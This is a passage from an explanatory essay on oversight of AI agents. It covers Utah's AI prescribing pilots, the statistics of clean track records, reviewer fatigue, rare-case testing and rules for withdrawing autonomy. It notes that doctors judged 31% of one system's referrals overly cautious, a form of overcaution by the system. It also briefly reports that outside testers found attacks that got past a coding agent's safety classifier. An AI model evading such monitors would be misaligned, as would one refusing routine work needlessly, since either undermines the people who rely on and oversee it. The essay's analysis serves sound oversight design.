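The result depends on the assumed catch rates. If the employees caught 17% of the errors, as the testers did early on, they would stop 17, more than the audit would find directly. Ghanem presents the prediction as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. The comparison also leaves out timing. Approval stops a wrong refund before the money leaves, while an audit may find it a month later. The 24-hour hold would help here too, if the auditor examined the sample before the retailer released the payments.

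Hsu and colleagues cite research on another weakness of live supervision. In automated driving and other systems, people who monitor a competent machine become slow and disengaged, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. A company should therefore measure how long its staff take to notice a planted fault and stop the agent, and use that time to set the agent's spending cap. If they take 30 minutes and the retailer can afford to lose €1,000, the agent should not be able to refund more than €1,000 in any half-hour.

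## Extending autonomy on the strength of a track record

If the retailer's invoice agent goes three months without a bad refund, someone will suggest doubling its €1,000 cap or auditing fewer refunds. The retailer now has some reason to think the agent will get a €40 refund right, although the money is no easier to recover than before. How much freedom that record justifies depends largely on how many cases it contains and whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. Utah has attached numbers to each step in its trials of AI prescribing, so the evidence behind each one can be worked out.

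### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system went live in January 2026. Nolla Health's pilot, which began in autumn 2026, goes further because its system assesses a patient's acne and issues the first prescription.

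In both pilots, doctors first approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, then review prescriptions after the system has issued them, and finally check only a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's original stages, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's.

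| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, covering 500 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Some each week |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter version of the acne stages. Two doctors approve each early prescription, and the monthly sample is at least 10%. To advance, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that requires it to refuse or hand over the case. The Doctronic agreement lists similar measures but sets no pass marks.

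The state lets the acne system choose only creams and other topical treatments, not oral medicines, and bars it from treating minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. The usual harm from a bad choice is irritated skin, and the patient can stop using the treatment.

Some drugs on Doctronic's list are much riskier. The 192 entries include vitamins and allergy tablets, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can be dangerous for a patient who has developed internal bleeding. The company proposed the list and says it left out injectable drugs for safety. Regulators, pharmacists and clinicians also gave input, and every prescribing pilot excludes controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

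The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a fair reason to continue the first stage, but it doesn't support moving to the second. The office now discusses new proposals with a working group from the board.

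### What the first results measure

About seven months after launch, Doctronic's system was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, which come from a small sample that the company's own doctors reviewed. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor.

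The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had wrongly approved. The 97% is therefore a poor guide to how often the system was right, though the 91% may understate it, since doctors also disagree with each other. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

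The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use without a doctor. Both reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the system never asked, neither doctor could have noticed the error from that information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The state has since listed better access among its improvements to the pilot.

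An agreement rate also counts a trivial disagreement and a fatal one equally. A system that meets the 95% standard over 500 cases could still have 25 disagreements. Doctronic's early disagreements were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

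### How much a clean record proves

If a system's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Unless the record is very short, that rate is close to 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
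|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. But if a system renewed 200,000 prescriptions a year, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 1,200 serious errors a year, compared with 20 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A single serious error among 500 cases would raise the upper bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

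It may seem unfair to require software to complete 30,000 cases without a serious error, since no newly qualified doctor has to. Doctronic also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that patients come to harm when they run out of medicine. A system that makes occasional mistakes could still be better than current practice.

This argument is good when applied to acne creams and allergy tablets, where a short record and a quick correction may be enough. It is weaker for blood thinners. Doctors have had years of supervised training, and one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a shared system can affect everyone who uses it.

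The state now requires 250 prescriptions from each group of drugs before that group can advance, which makes Doctronic's record more informative. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients could have included only five who took blood thinners. Five cases without an error would leave an upper bound of about 45% on the error rate for those drugs, even though the bound for all 250 patients was 1.2%.

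Relaxing review also means that further evidence accumulates more slowly. Once doctors check only 10% of prescriptions, the system has to issue 300,000 before they have reviewed 30,000. If it made one serious error in a year, there would be a 90% chance that no doctor reviewed that prescription.

### Three assumptions behind the bound

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 100 patients account for 250 prescriptions, and the system misunderstands a patient's history in the same way each time, the record may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases would. The upper bound would then be closer to 3% than to 1.2%.

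The bound also depends on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they would catch only half, 500 apparently clean cases support a bound of 1.2% rather than 0.6%. Approval fatigue makes this worse. As a system performs better, its reviewers see fewer errors and have less reason to keep looking, so a long clean record may partly reflect their fatigue.

Finally, a track record is good evidence only if the system stays the same. Doctors considered 31% of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, and the company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. Suppose the system refers 280 of 1,000 requests. At that rate, about 87 of the referrals would be unnecessary and 193 justified. If the tuned system approves all 87 but also 5% of the justified ones, it will wrongly approve about ten renewals that the old version would have sent to a doctor, and nobody could have predicted those errors from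 the old version's clean record.

Even a clear improvement can introduce new errors. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those and miss about 18 that the old one had caught. A company that compared only the totals would rightly prefer the new version, but it would not know which 18 attacks were newly getting through.

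A company can run old cases through a new version of an AI system and have doctors review only those where the system's answer has changed. This saves a lot of work, but it cannot fully replace testing on fresh cases, because if the new version asks a patient a different question, the old record does not contain the patient's answer.

### Rare cases need their own tests

Routine cases provide little evidence about rare ones, even when all three assumptions hold. Suppose one renewal request in 500 comes from a patient who has developed a condition that makes the drug dangerous, and the system approves every such request. There is a 61% chance that none of these requests will appear among the first 250, in which case the system could pass the first stage without an error.

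Testing those cases deliberately is much faster than waiting for them. The company could invent 300 patients with such conditions and see whether the system refers all of them. If it did, the upper bound on its miss rate for these patients would be about 1%. Since they make up one request in 500, the system would miss such a patient in at most about 1 in 50,000 requests. Showing the same thing with real requests would require reviewing 150,000 of them.

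This works only if the invented patients resemble real ones and the company has a good estimate of how common the condition is. Nobody can invent a case for a danger they have not thought of, so the state should also want real cases. But it would learn more about how the system handles blood thinners from a few hundred difficult tests than from another thousand requests for allergy tablets.

### Autonomy that grows by habit

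In Utah, somebody has to decide that a system may advance, and the office has to approve the decision. Developers who use Claude Code can give it more autonomy with a click, without tallying its track record. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

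In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had their own rules for approving shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic.

Users may have sensible reasons for giving an agent more autonomy. Someone who has watched it run the same tests 200 times has learned something about how it handles them. But a permission can stay in place after the work it was meant for has changed. A developer might allow all Python scripts when the project contains only tests, and forget the rule by the time a colleague adds a script that emails every customer. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

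The increase in auto-approval may also exaggerate how much individuals change. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusted it more from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, which suggests a more favourable reading. They may have stopped approving every step because they now watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. A newcomer who approves each command has less need to interrupt, since they can refuse the next one.

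The figures are consistent with this reading but do not establish it, because a user may interrupt only to change a button's colour. To know whether experienced users supervise better, Anthropic would have to measure how many dangerous actions they stop, as it did with paid testers. A user's own track record also gives less assurance than it seems to. Even after 750 sessions without a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.4%, or one in 250 sessions. For someone who starts five sessions a day, that could mean one serious error every 50 working days.

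Anthropic's own decision was more deliberate. The company tested auto mode against human reviewers and outside attackers before making it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. But Anthropic judged evidence about its own product, whereas a Utah company needs the agreement of a public office that can also end the pilot.

### When to take autonomy back

Utah's acne pilot already has part of a rule for withdrawing autonomy. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing then stops, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's three-stage plan has no such provision, though the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

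Waiting for a severe event means that a patient has already come to harm. A sound rule would also respond to earlier signs, and to changes that make the old record less relevant:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Severe harm or a missed hard stop | Full review of everything the fault could affect |
| Too many minor errors in the sample | Full review of that group of drugs |
| A new model version or new instructions | Replay of old cases and difficult tests, then full review of a set number of new cases |
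| A new drug or type of patient | A separate record, starting from zero |
| Missing reviews or reports | Full review until they resume |

The company and the state should agree in advance on a numerical limit for minor errors. Suppose doctors check 100 prescriptions a week and normally find a minor error in 0.5% of them. A rule that restores full review after four errors in one week would cause a false alarm about once in 11 years. If the error rate rose to 3%, the rule would restore full review after about three weeks on average. The state could use a lower limit for blood thinners and accept more false alarms.

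Demotion should not have to wait for someone to find the cause. The company can restore the system's freedom within days if the alarm proves false, but it may not be able to undo the harm from another week of bad prescriptions. Someone without a financial interest in the system should be able to order the demotion, and the most serious events should trigger it automatically.

The company also needs enough doctors to carry out full review. If its system renews 2,000 prescriptions a week and each review takes five minutes, full review requires about 167 hours, or nearly five full-time doctors. Reviewing a 10% sample takes only half of one doctor's time. If the company lets the other doctors go and then has to resume full review, it will have to delay renewals, and some patients will run out of medicine. It should therefore arrange reserve staff before giving the system more autonomy, or limit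 the number of patients to what its doctors could handle under full review.

After a system is demoted, doctors should search its earlier prescriptions for the same fault, starting from the last version known to be free of it. The repaired version has no record of its own, so it should pass tests for that fault and complete a new series of reviewed cases before its autonomy is restored.

A strict rule gives companies a reason to hide errors. The state can reduce the temptation by penalizing concealment more heavily than an honest report. For example, a company that reports a fault might lose autonomy for one group of drugs until it has completed another 250 prescriptions, while one that conceals it loses the whole pilot. The threat works only if the state has other ways of discovering faults, such as audits and complaints from patients and pharmacists.
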